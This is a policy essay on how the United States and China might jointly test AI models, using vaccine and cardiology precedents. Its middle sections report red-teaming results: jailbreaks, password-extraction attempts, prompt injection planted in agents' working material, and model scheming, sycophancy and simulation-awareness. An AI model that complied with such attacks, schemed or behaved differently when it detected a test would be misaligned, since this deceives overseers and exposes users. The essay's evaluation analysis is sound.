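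Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and a list of who must be told about one. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. The difficulty is political, because governments and companies try to write standards that favour themselves.

The risk of sharing infrastructure varies more. Sharing evaluation software such as Inspect or Moonshot probably exposes nothing sensitive. A shared computing centre is riskier, because the computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models.

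Evaluations, like infrastructure, are among the harder areas for cooperation. The methods that draw out a model's best performance on a dangerous task can also improve the model. A reliable scoring method can help someone build a model that attacks computer networks, because it shows them whether they are making progress. A test of that ability may also use secret information about the networks. A hands-on joint test may require each side to give the other access to its models and testing systems, creating a chance to tamper with them.

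These objections apply to some evaluation work much more than to the rest. The authors see limited risk in writing a set of test questions together. They also have little concern about research into whether tests are reliable, for instance whether a model scored well because its training data contained the answers. They think it would be less risky for rivals to evaluate the systems that monitor and restrain a model than to evaluate the model itself.

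The ranking has two limits that matter to a negotiator. First, it covers only risks, and the authors leave the benefits of each area to later research. An area can look safe because little of importance happens in it. Agreeing on a definition of "incident", for example, would not help either government find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. Second, the authors all list Western affiliations, and Chinese specialists might order the areas differently. Data centre inspections, for example, could look worse to a government that is short of advanced chips and does not want Washington to know how many it has.

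Still, the paper distinguishes coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they work on it jointly. Coordination would make evaluations easier to arrange. Two governments could agree on a test, run it on their own models and compare the scores. They would exchange only the questions and results, which is much safer than exchanging models, but each side would have to trust the other's scores.

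### Levels of access to a model

If one side tests the other's model, the two have to agree on how much access the tester gets. Most customers use a commercial model through a public interface, usually called an API, which sends their requests to the company's computers and returns the model's answers, so they never hold a copy of the model. Companies often add filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and they can switch these off for a particular tester. Deeper access would include the company's internal records and, at the deepest level, the model's weights, or trained parameters.

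| Access | What a tester can learn | What the owner gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model behaves for ordinary users, with all filters on | Little more than any customer gets, though the answers could be used for distillation |
| Interface with some safeguards relaxed | What the model does when outside filters do not stop it | Harmful answers, and knowledge of which attacks work |
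| Internal records, such as training data, logs and earlier test results | Whether the model trained on the test questions, and whether it misbehaved during development | Methods that a competitor could copy |
| Full weights | Abilities that the model hides or refuses to use, which a tester can look for by retraining it or studying its internal activity | The model itself, for good |

Sabin's transfer corresponds to the bottom two rows together: the strain could reproduce, and he explained how to make it.

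The table leaves out what the tester reveals. Anyone who tests a model through an interface sends every question to the owner's computers. A government that wanted to know whether a foreign model could help build a biological weapon would have to show a foreign company its questions, which might contain the knowledge it wanted to protect. A tester that has the weights can run the model on its own machines, where the owner can't see the questions. So the more an arrangement exposes the model, the better it protects the questions. Secure environments that keep test data private might ease this conflict, but Bucknall and colleagues describe early experiments with them only as proofs of concept.

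Testing is also more valuable before a model's release, when finding a fault can still prevent harm, than afterwards, when the tester can only ask for a repair. In 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute obtained access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The two companies have been more cautious about giving each other access.

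### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. This is the closest AI competitors have come to a joint test so far, although both companies are American and answer to the same courts.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. All these models were already on the market. OpenAI (2025) reports that it accessed the Claude models through a public API and that both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, which puts the exercise in the second row of the table.

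OpenAI tested four kinds of behaviour. One was whether a model follows its "instruction hierarchy", in which the rules set by the company and by an application's developer outrank a user's requests. In the simplest of these tests, testers give a model a secret password and try to trick it into revealing the password. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores on the main set of password tests. On a harder version with secret phrases, the Claude models matched or slightly outperformed OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Opus 4 did fail in one case, where it identified a request to repeat its instructions as a trick but included the password in its refusal.

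The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's trained refusals. They declined to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. The OpenAI models declined less often but made up more answers. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own aims. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

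Anthropic tested for other things, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, helping with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests. The Decoder reports that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, while Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes o3 and o4-mini as in line with them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried Anthropic more because they were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

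The two reports cannot be used to rank the companies' models, because the companies asked different questions and each knew its own models far better than the other's. OpenAI ran its tests on its own models as well as on Claude, but even that comparison is uneven. For one of the instruction tests, people had found conversations that made particular OpenAI models fail, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude did well, as OpenAI expected, since nobody had looked for conversations that would make Claude fail. The companies also format their instructions differently, so OpenAI dropped some tests. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models looked weaker than o3 until OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

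Still, the exercise found real faults without requiring either company to hand over its weights or an unreleased model. But testing only released models limited the value of the results. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, and Anthropic had not tested it, so readers learned about faults in OpenAI's previous generation of models. Two governments that test only released models will have the same problem, and it will be worse if they take a year to negotiate the test.

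### The agreement that fell through in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to testing each other's models again. They and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test for weaknesses and dangers, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

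OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to test each other's AI reached the contract stage and then stopped. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a summary of the reporting that gives the cause as "unknown reasons". The reasons Ehsan suggests are an outsider's guesses.

The draft covered only models that anyone could already pay to use, and the companies had accepted similar access a year earlier. So although they may reasonably have feared that a tester would learn where a competitor's model breaks and could use its answers for distillation, that fear does not explain much.

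Ehsan's argument about liability is better. If a competitor warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous, and the company sells the model anyway and someone gets hurt, the warning becomes evidence against the company. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar testing scheme, said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous". A company that refuses the test won't receive such a warning. Ehsan concludes that such testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary, because the first company to join takes on a risk that others avoid. That goes too far, since the 2025 exercise was voluntary and both companies published their findings. Lawyers may simply have looked more closely the second time.

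The failure also did not end contact between the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

An American and a Chinese laboratory would have a harder time with the same contract. If one kept the other's data, the injured party would have to sue in a court the other side does not trust. A promise not to keep data is also nearly impossible to check from outside. Negotiators would do better to assume the other side will keep whatever it receives and choose what to send accordingly. Warnings between states also carry political risk. If Chinese testers told Washington that an American model was dangerous and someone later misused it, members of Congress would want to know who had read the warning and done nothing.

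### Models that a rival can download

Open-weight models remove much of this difficulty because their developers have already released the weights, which are the most any tester could ask for. Anyone who downloads such a model can test it in private, retrain it and look inside it without the developer's agreement or knowledge.

In September 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI safety institute, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's staff downloaded the models and ran them on their own servers. With a common jailbreaking technique, they got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models they tested. They also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as reading email or using websites. Agents built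 on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working on.

Those are large differences, and people who use DeepSeek's models ought to know about them. But Americans chose the questions, graded the answers and announced the results, so this was not a joint test. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. One part of the evaluation measured how often the models repeated what CAISI considered false narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese official could easily dismiss the whole evaluation as advertising for American companies. The comparison is also open to a technical objection, because a downloaded model runs without any filters that its developer's own service might add,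 whereas closed models such as GPT-5 run on their makers' computers, where filters may have stopped some of the attacks.

Open weights also leave the two countries in unequal positions. Leading Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their best models, while leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also barred users in China from their services. American testers can therefore learn a great deal about Chinese models without permission, while Chinese testers need it for most of what they want to know about American models. This gives Washington less reason to bargain for access, and it gives Beijing grounds to complain that its companies have received only criticism for being open.

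Washington can download a Chinese model and test it alone, but that will not get Chinese agreement with the results. If CAISI finds a fault and DeepSeek's engineers do not believe it, they will not fix it, and the model will keep circulating among criminals in both countries. For that agreement, the Americans would have to let Chinese scientists help choose the test and repeat it. A model that both sides can download suits this well, since each can run the same test on the same files. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss, so the first test need not be limited to Chinese models.

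### Choosing a first subject

A simple rule would be to pick a question that both governments want answered and can answer using only things that neither would mind the other keeping.

The rule excludes biological weapons, because neither side would want the other to keep the test questions. False or biased content, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a less sensitive topic, may be an even worse choice for the United States and China. The two governments disagree about what is false, so a joint panel could not agree on the correct answers to questions about Taiwan, for example.

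Attacks on agents are more promising for joint testing. An agent that reads a company's email may come across a message telling it to forward the company's passwords, and a badly trained agent will do so. Criminals can exploit this weakness in either country, whoever made the model. Testers can use a harmless stand-in for the valuable secret, as OpenAI did with its passwords, and they need no expert panel to decide whether the model gave it away. Chinese and American testers can also each write convincing attacks in their own language, and Bucknall and colleagues think international cooperation is especially useful for testing models in several languages.

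The one real objection is that working attacks are useful to spies. If Chinese testers use their best attacks in a joint test, American intelligence officers will learn them, and the attacks may also work on closed models that nobody agreed to test. The two sides could use only attacks that are already public, but the test would then be easier, and strong models might all get perfect scores, as three did on OpenAI's password test. Each side could make it harder by writing new variations on the published attacks while keeping its unpublished methods secret. The scores would still understate what a determined attacker could do, and both governments should know that before they announce them.

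## Agreeing on how to measure

Suppose an American team reports that an agent resisted 90 per cent of attacks, and a Chinese team reports 80 per cent for a different agent. The gap may come from the agents or from how the teams ran and scored the test, and the scores alone don't show which. Pooling the results doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a difference in method. Two laboratories therefore have to measure the same sample and get nearly the same answer before anyone can combine their results. In 1967 nobody knew whether the world's smallpox vaccine makers could do this.

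### Smallpox vaccine

The smallpox vaccine contained a live related virus, vaccinia, which most producers grew on the skin of calves or sheep. Heat destroys vaccinia, so liquid vaccine lasted only a few days without refrigeration. Good freeze-dried vaccine stayed potent for over a month in the tropics.

The WHO's standard for smallpox vaccine was at least 100 million infectious units per millilitre, both at the start and after four weeks at 37 °C, according to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, another chapter of the official history by Fenner and colleagues. To count the units, a technician dilutes the vaccine, spreads a little on a membrane inside a fertilised hen's egg and counts the white spots, or pocks, that the virus produces. Many laboratories used rougher methods, such as vaccinating ten children and counting how many reacted.

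In February 1967 the WHO's smallpox unit began a survey of 77 laboratories that made vaccine, and 59 answered. Of these, 31 reported that their last three batches were all strong enough, but only 16 reported that all three had passed the heat test. When 20 laboratories sent samples to an independent laboratory, 47 of 74 batches failed, including 22 of the 35 intended for the eradication campaign. The producers had probably picked batches they expected to pass. The WHO concluded that no more than a tenth of the vaccine in use in countries with smallpox met its standard.

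The WHO already tested the vaccine that governments donated to it, but those donations covered less than 2 per cent of the need, and a test report could take more than a year. Its secretariat regarded direct donations between two governments as a matter for those governments. The Soviet Union donated about 700 million doses directly between 1961 and 1966, so most donated Soviet vaccine had reached patients without a WHO test.

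The WHO had no laboratories of its own, so it hired the Connaught laboratories in Toronto and the National Institute of Public Health in Bilthoven, in the Netherlands. Canada and the Netherlands both belonged to NATO, yet Soviet producers sent samples of their donated batches to Bilthoven. They may have accepted this more readily because Soviet experts had helped write the rules. In March 1968 specialists from Moscow, Philadelphia, Toronto, Bilthoven and Prague met in Geneva, then inspected production laboratories in Moscow and Philadelphia, and agreed on a manual for making and testing the vaccine. The Lister Institute in Britain, which had the best technology, refused them a visit to protect its trade secrets. But it let its head of vaccine production advise them, and the manual's first draft drew mainly on Lister methods.

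The testers still got different answers for the same vaccine. WHO rules called for eggs of "about 12 days' incubation", and some laboratories used eggs a day younger or older. Alan Bernstein, of Wyeth Laboratories in Philadelphia, tested the same samples on eggs of different ages. On average, 11-day eggs made a vaccine look about a third as strong as 12-day eggs did, and 13-day eggs made it look twice as strong. Two careful laboratories following the same rules could therefore get results that differed sixfold. The WHO settled on exactly 12 days and a fixed volume of fluid.

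Bilthoven also sent out ampoules of a reference vaccine of known strength. A laboratory that got the wrong figure for the reference knew its own testing was at fault. When a producer and Bilthoven disagreed about a batch, they repeated the test. Fenner and colleagues write that these investigations helped keep the producers' confidence in Bilthoven's results.

The share of failing batches fell from 64 per cent in 1967 to 22 per cent in 1969 and 6 per cent in 1973. It rose again in some years, but in 1980 all 46 batches passed. Part of the improvement came from several governments closing laboratories whose vaccine kept failing. That served the campaign just as well, but it means the figures exaggerate how much the average laboratory improved.

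Some of the batches that failed before 1971 were Soviet. The failures worried both the WHO and the Soviet Union, which gave 298 million of the 465 million doses that the WHO received for the campaign between 1967 and 1984. The WHO could not easily replace those doses. After what Fenner and colleagues call "an intensive review of procedures", Soviet vaccine regularly met the standard, though they do not record what had been wrong. Some American vaccine for jet injectors also fell short in the early years, as did Swiss batches in 1972 and Canadian ones in 1974. Soviet officials could treat a bad result as a production problem because the same laboratories were failing Western vaccine by the same rules.

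### Blood fats and heart disease

American and Soviet heart specialists faced a similar problem with cholesterol. To learn whether blood fats explained differences in heart disease between their countries, they had to know that a high reading meant the same thing in Moscow and Minneapolis.

The two governments set up a joint programme on heart disease in 1972, and clinics for studying blood fats opened in Moscow and Leningrad in 1974. The clinics closely followed the protocol of an American study that screened 60,502 people at ten North American clinics, according to the National Institutes of Health description reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Lipid Research Clinics Population Studies*. Both countries used shared quality controls for the blood tests and the same kinds of interviews, diet records and electrocardiograms. The Soviet survey covered 6,990 men aged 40 to 59 and used automated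 standard methods, according to its Russian report, *Уровень общего холестерина, триглицеридов и α-липопротеидного холестерина в крови мужчин 40-59 лет*.

Copying a protocol is quicker than negotiating one, but it lets the side that wrote it decide what both sides will measure. That probably mattered less for cholesterol than it would for AI.

Dutch and Soviet scientists left a fuller account of the laboratory work in their heart study, which they ran in Rotterdam and in Kaunas, Soviet Lithuania, with help from the CDC in Atlanta. Boerma used the study as an example of standardisation in a 1979 thesis. The two laboratories analysed common control samples, exchanged blood from patients and compared every detail of their procedures on site. They also set limits in advance for rejecting a bad run.

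The Rotterdam and Kaunas laboratories' glucose results came within 2 per cent of the target values, but their cholesterol results were consistently 6 to 8 per cent too high. This shared error does little harm to a comparison between the two cities, because it raises both cities' figures by about the same proportion. But it does matter if a doctor compares a patient's reading with a fixed danger level, or if a laboratory with a different method joins the study. Similarly, two AI testing teams using the same flawed scoring program could correctly find which model did better but misjudge how dangerous either model is.

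### The pilot test of November 2024

The International Network has run three joint tests of AI models, all among partners. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member and did not take part in any of the tests.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, with advice from other members. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the aim was to learn how to test together, so the teams accepted public question sets that were already too easy for leading models. One set contained school arithmetic problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions the text did not answer, to see whether the model would invent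 an answer.

| Team | Arithmetic (% correct) | Reading (F1 score) | Instructions in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, after a first result of 89.9 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

(The F1 score combines precision, *P*, which falls when an answer contains wrong material, with recall, *R*, which falls when it leaves out right material. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).)

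In arithmetic, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but their first scores differed by more than six points. They shared their code and the model's full output, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to within a fraction of a point of the American one.

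The gap in reading, by contrast, arose because the Americans had spent more time improving their instructions, which helped the model do better. Debugging could not remove this gap, because each team had correctly measured how the model performed with the instructions it was given. The teams had to decide whether to measure how the model performs for an ordinary user or how well it can perform for a determined one. Governments worried about misuse would usually want the second measurement.

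The Americans also tested the model on a set of questions in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

### The multilingual test of February 2025

The next exercise addressed the language problem. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States helped analyze the results.

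The teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. They produced 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the prompts in every language. Another AI model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew each language checked its judgments.

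The models looked about equally safe in most languages by the judge's scores. The human reviewers disagreed with the judge in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi, for which developers have less training text. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, despite detailed guides, and some languages had only a few reviewers. Each reported result came from a single run, although earlier trials in English, Japanese and Chinese had given consistent totals.

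Britain led a separate cybersecurity test of Mistral Large. It used 40 hacking exercises from the public set Cybench, in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French set, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on the instructions before they started and used the same program, Inspect, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results.

### The test of AI agents in July 2025

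The third exercise, published on 17 July 2025, was the largest. The same nine members took part without the United States, although one strand used software that CAISI had written. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in detail.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of private information. It gave two agents, called Model A and Model B, 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were innocent but exposed the agent to planted instructions, a kind of attack that would suit a first joint test by the United States and China. A third group was innocent but carelessly worded, so an agent might send a password to the wrong person.

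Model A passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and Model B 23 per cent. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing an innocent request or, in the carelessly worded tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and a government could not use it to tell whether an agent was dangerous or incompetent.

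Translation also introduced errors. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code, so the agent searched for something that did not exist.

Two further models, C and D, judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks respectively. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin. In a test between the United States and China, a judge that marked English answers leniently and Mandarin answers harshly could make Chinese-language safeguards look worse even if they were equally good. With 156 tasks, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks, far fewer than the judges got wrong.

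In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, the European Union and Australia gave two open-weight models 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool, rewording the instructions or doubling the limit for each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) made no significant difference. The choice of task set mattered most. Single attempts were unreliable, and one model solved 57 per cent of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but failed the same tasks on others. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

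Higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one of the two models. Seah and colleagues report that it was Model E, but UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, says it was Model F. One of these must be a mistake, though it does little damage because both models are anonymous. Between rivals, the same mistake in a public statement could start a quarrel over whose model had failed, so both sides should check the final text against the logs.

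UK AISI also reports that the agents encountered faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made the scores too low.

### The consensus of February 2026

After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the Network published eight points on which its members agreed. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) dates the statement to 12 February. The British version, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists them. Evaluators should:

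1. state what a test is for before they run it;
2. explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
3. decide whether they want a model's best performance or its everyday performance;
4. check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts;
5. describe each evaluation separately;
6. make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
7. report uncertainty and make tests realistic;
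8. consider other languages and cultures.

The United States also published the statement, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so it still supported common methods after missing the July test.

These principles are sound, and most come from mistakes made in the three exercises. But they are imprecise enough that two teams could follow all eight and still set different limits on a model's output. The members also left open how much evaluators should reveal about their methods, which may be the hardest question for rivals.

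More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the Network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) distinguishes between producing answers and scoring them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Instructions and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because wording that suits one model may handicap another. Evaluators should adjust the instructions and settings on one set of questions and report results only from another set that they have not looked at. They should also keep full logs, record the exact version of the model and check any AI judge against human judgments.

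This guidance covers automatically graded tests of ability. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and tests of what a model tends to do, the subjects most likely to interest Washington and Beijing. Guidance on agents is due next. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Seoul meeting, does not mention a fourth joint test.

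Chinese testers can read all of this and could adopt it now, as the Moscow clinics adopted the American protocol. But a government that objects to closed groups is unlikely to accept ten others' rules unchanged. The smallpox manual is a better precedent because a Soviet laboratory was one of the five that wrote it. The Network's guidance could serve as a first draft, as the Lister Institute's methods did in 1968.

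The idea of a reference vaccine also works well for AI testing. Before testing anything that matters, both sides could download the same open-weight model, run the same public questions and compare scores. If the scores differ, the fault is in somebody's method, and the two sides can look for it in logs that contain no secrets. The pilot worked this way. A model is a less exact reference than an ampoule of vaccine, since it can behave differently on different computers and its output varies somewhat even at a temperature of zero. The two sides would have to use the same software and numerical precision as well as the same model file. They would also need new questions from time to time, in case the model had trained on the old ones.

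### Moricizine and misleading measures

Two laboratories can follow the same protocol, get the same number and still misunderstand what it means. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable that a drug that suppressed the beats would save lives. Doctors can tell within days whether a drug suppresses the beats, but finding out whether it prevents deaths takes hundreds of patients and many months.

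Soviet chemists made the antiarrhythmic drug moricizine, which they called Ethmozine, in 1964. It has a limited link to the medical exchanges. The American cardiologist Lown devotes a chapter of *Prescription for Survival* to the American–Soviet task force on sudden cardiac death. Soviet researchers contributed a study of Ethmozine to the first joint symposium on that subject, at Yalta in October 1977. These connections do not prove that the exchanges led to the drug's American licence. But according to *Clinical development of moricizine as an antiarrhythmic agent* (1990), the drug was developed mainly in the two countries, and 1,374 adults received it in American studies.

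The US Food and Drug Administration approved Ethmozine in 1990 for life-threatening irregular heartbeats. Pink Sheet's *DuPONT's ETHMOZINE APPROVED FOR TREATING LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS* reports that DuPont, which held the licence, called this the first such approval of a Soviet drug licensed to an American firm.

By then American researchers were running the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to find out whether suppressing extra beats saved the lives of patients with mild or no symptoms. They first gave each patient a drug openly. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to stay on the drug or take a placebo, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Everyone in the randomized trial had therefore already done well on the usual measure.

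Two other drugs, encainide and flecainide, proved deadly. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). The researchers stopped giving both drugs and continued with moricizine alone in CAST-II. They also tried to recruit patients at higher risk, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). At DuPont's press briefing in 1990, one of the trial's investigators said that moricizine's safety record clearly distinguished it from similar drugs, Medtech Insight reported.

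CAST-II also stopped early because too many patients died in their first 14 days on moricizine. In the longer phase, 49 patients on the drug died or suffered cardiac arrest from irregular heartbeats, compared with 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) quotes the investigators' conclusion that this use of moricizine was "not only ineffective but also harmful". The result did not settle whether the drug helps people with life-threatening irregular heartbeats, for whom the FDA had approved it.

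The researchers had measured the heartbeats correctly but wrongly assumed that changing the heartbeat count would change the death rate. Better standardisation between Moscow and Washington would only have made them more confident in that assumption.

AI testers run the same risk, because they use scores in place of harm that they cannot observe in advance. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. In the 2025 agent test, for example, some agents passed because they copied an attacker's planted instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as a command. A more capable agent might understand the command and obey it. A few agents also appeared to notice that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how they would act with a real bank account.

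A stand-in measure can still be useful if someone checks it against what it stands in for. The smallpox programme did this on a small scale when the four-week heat test was holding up supplies. Isao Arita of the WHO and the Bilthoven laboratory boiled samples from 139 batches for an hour and compared the results with those of the four-week test. Every batch that stayed above a certain strength after boiling also passed the four-week test, so the WHO accepted such batches at once. The others still went through the four-week test. Rejecting them would have wasted usable vaccine, because batches from Iran consistently failed the boiling test but usually passed the longer one.

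For AI agents, the equivalent of the slow test is tracking what happens after release. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could help if each side recorded which model an attacker had exploited and how. Testers could then check whether low scores had predicted the incidents. That would take years, and companies may not want to report their failures. In the meantime, a joint announcement could give the share of known attacks that the agents resisted, without calling the agents safe.

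## Running a trial that the other side will believe

Agreeing on how to measure results helps little if one side does all the measuring and the other suspects it of lying. In the polio trials the Soviets did the measuring, and at first the Americans could only read their reports. Yet in August 1960 the American government judged Sabin's vaccine suitable for use in the United States. By then an American virologist had inspected the trials, other countries had run their own, and American laboratories had compared Sabin's strains with those of his competitors.

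### From 67 children to 77 million people

The Soviet researchers began with people close to them, as Sabin had. Smirnova (2023) reports in *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization*, using Soviet health ministry archives, that Smorodintsev's granddaughter, Chumakov's children and employees of their institutes took the vaccine before the trials or early in them. This may have reassured colleagues, but the group was too small to reveal a rare harm, and employees may find it hard to refuse their director.

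In April 1957 Smorodintsev got permission to test the vaccine in closed institutions in Leningrad, where a virus that turned harmful would have been less likely to spread. He started with 67 children, according to Vargha (2018), in *Sabin Saves the Day*, a history of the vaccine in Hungary and its neighbours. By July 1958 about 1,200 children in Leningrad orphanages had taken the vaccine. His team also passed the virus through the intestines of non-immune children ten times in succession to see whether it grew more dangerous. Its virulence varied at random, according to Лашкевич (2013), in *История создания в 1959 г. живой вакцины из аттенуированных штаммов А. Сэбина*, a review by a virologist at Chumakov's institute.

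In August 1958 Smorodintsev applied to vaccinate 20,000 people and Chumakov 100,000. At a ministry meeting that month, one neurologist worried that the virus would spread easily in cities without sewers, and another pointed out that American health authorities were hesitating to run such a trial. In October O. V. Baroyan, an epidemiologist the ministry had assigned to the trials, proposed limiting them to 20,000 people in two towns that had little contact with the rest of the country. Smorodintsev and Chumakov took personal responsibility for any harm, and Smirnova thinks they risked their freedom as well as their careers by doing so.

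The first large vaccinations took place in the Baltic republics in early 1959. The ministry had planned to vaccinate 100,000 people, but within four months more than 500,000 had received the vaccine in Estonia, Lithuania and Kazakhstan. The trial had become a vaccination campaign before anyone had finished evaluating it. As late as October 1959, the head of the Russian republic's sanitary directorate forbade local stations to use the vaccine because the trials were not complete. On 16 December, the Soviet health minister ordered the vaccination of everyone aged between two months and 20 years by July 1960.

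| Period | People vaccinated | Where, or who they were | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 67 | Children in Smorodintsev's first trial | Vargha |
| By July 1958 | About 1,200 | Children in Leningrad orphanages | Smirnova |
| Early 1959 | About 40,000 | Children up to 14 in the Baltic republics, using virus that Sabin had sent | Лашкевич |
| By May 1959 | More than 2 million | Eight Soviet republics | Smirnova |
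| All of 1959 | 15.2 million | Fourteen republics, by Vargha's count | *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* |
| 1960 | 72 million or 77.5 million | Mostly aged 2 months to 20 years | Лашкевич; *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* |

Published totals of people vaccinated run from about 10 million to nearly 100 million, mainly because they cover different periods. The lowest is the American vaccine scientist Stanley Plotkin's recollection in an interview with Musa, *Life in vaccine science* (2018). Лашкевич gives 13.5 million for 1959, but counts only vaccine from Chumakov's institute. *Immunological and epidemiological effectiveness of live poliomyelitis vaccine in the USSR* (Smorodintsev, Drobyshevskaya and colleagues, 1960) reports that Smorodintsev's group vaccinated another 1.7 million children in 1959, which brings the total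 to the published 15.2 million. Adding 1959 and 1960 gives about 93 million, but this counts many people twice, because the order of December 1959 covered everyone in the age group, including those who had already taken the vaccine.

### What the Soviet scientists reported

About 95 per cent of the people vaccinated in 1959 and 1960 took the vaccine in small sweets. Soviet laboratories tested whether it produced immunity, looked for the vaccine virus in people who had taken it, and checked whether the virus passed to those around them. Smorodintsev and colleagues called the vaccine "highly effective and quite innocuous".

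Before 1959 the three Baltic republics had about 1,000 cases of polio a year. In the third quarter of 1959, after the first vaccinations, they had fewer than 20. Лашкевич compares a year with a quarter, which exaggerates the fall, but polio peaks in summer and autumn. Even if only a third of the usual cases came in those three months, the number fell by about 94 per cent. The much wider vaccination that spring is a better explanation than the one he gives, which is the vaccination of 40,000 children with Sabin's own material. Those children were surely too few to protect republics with about six million inhabitants.

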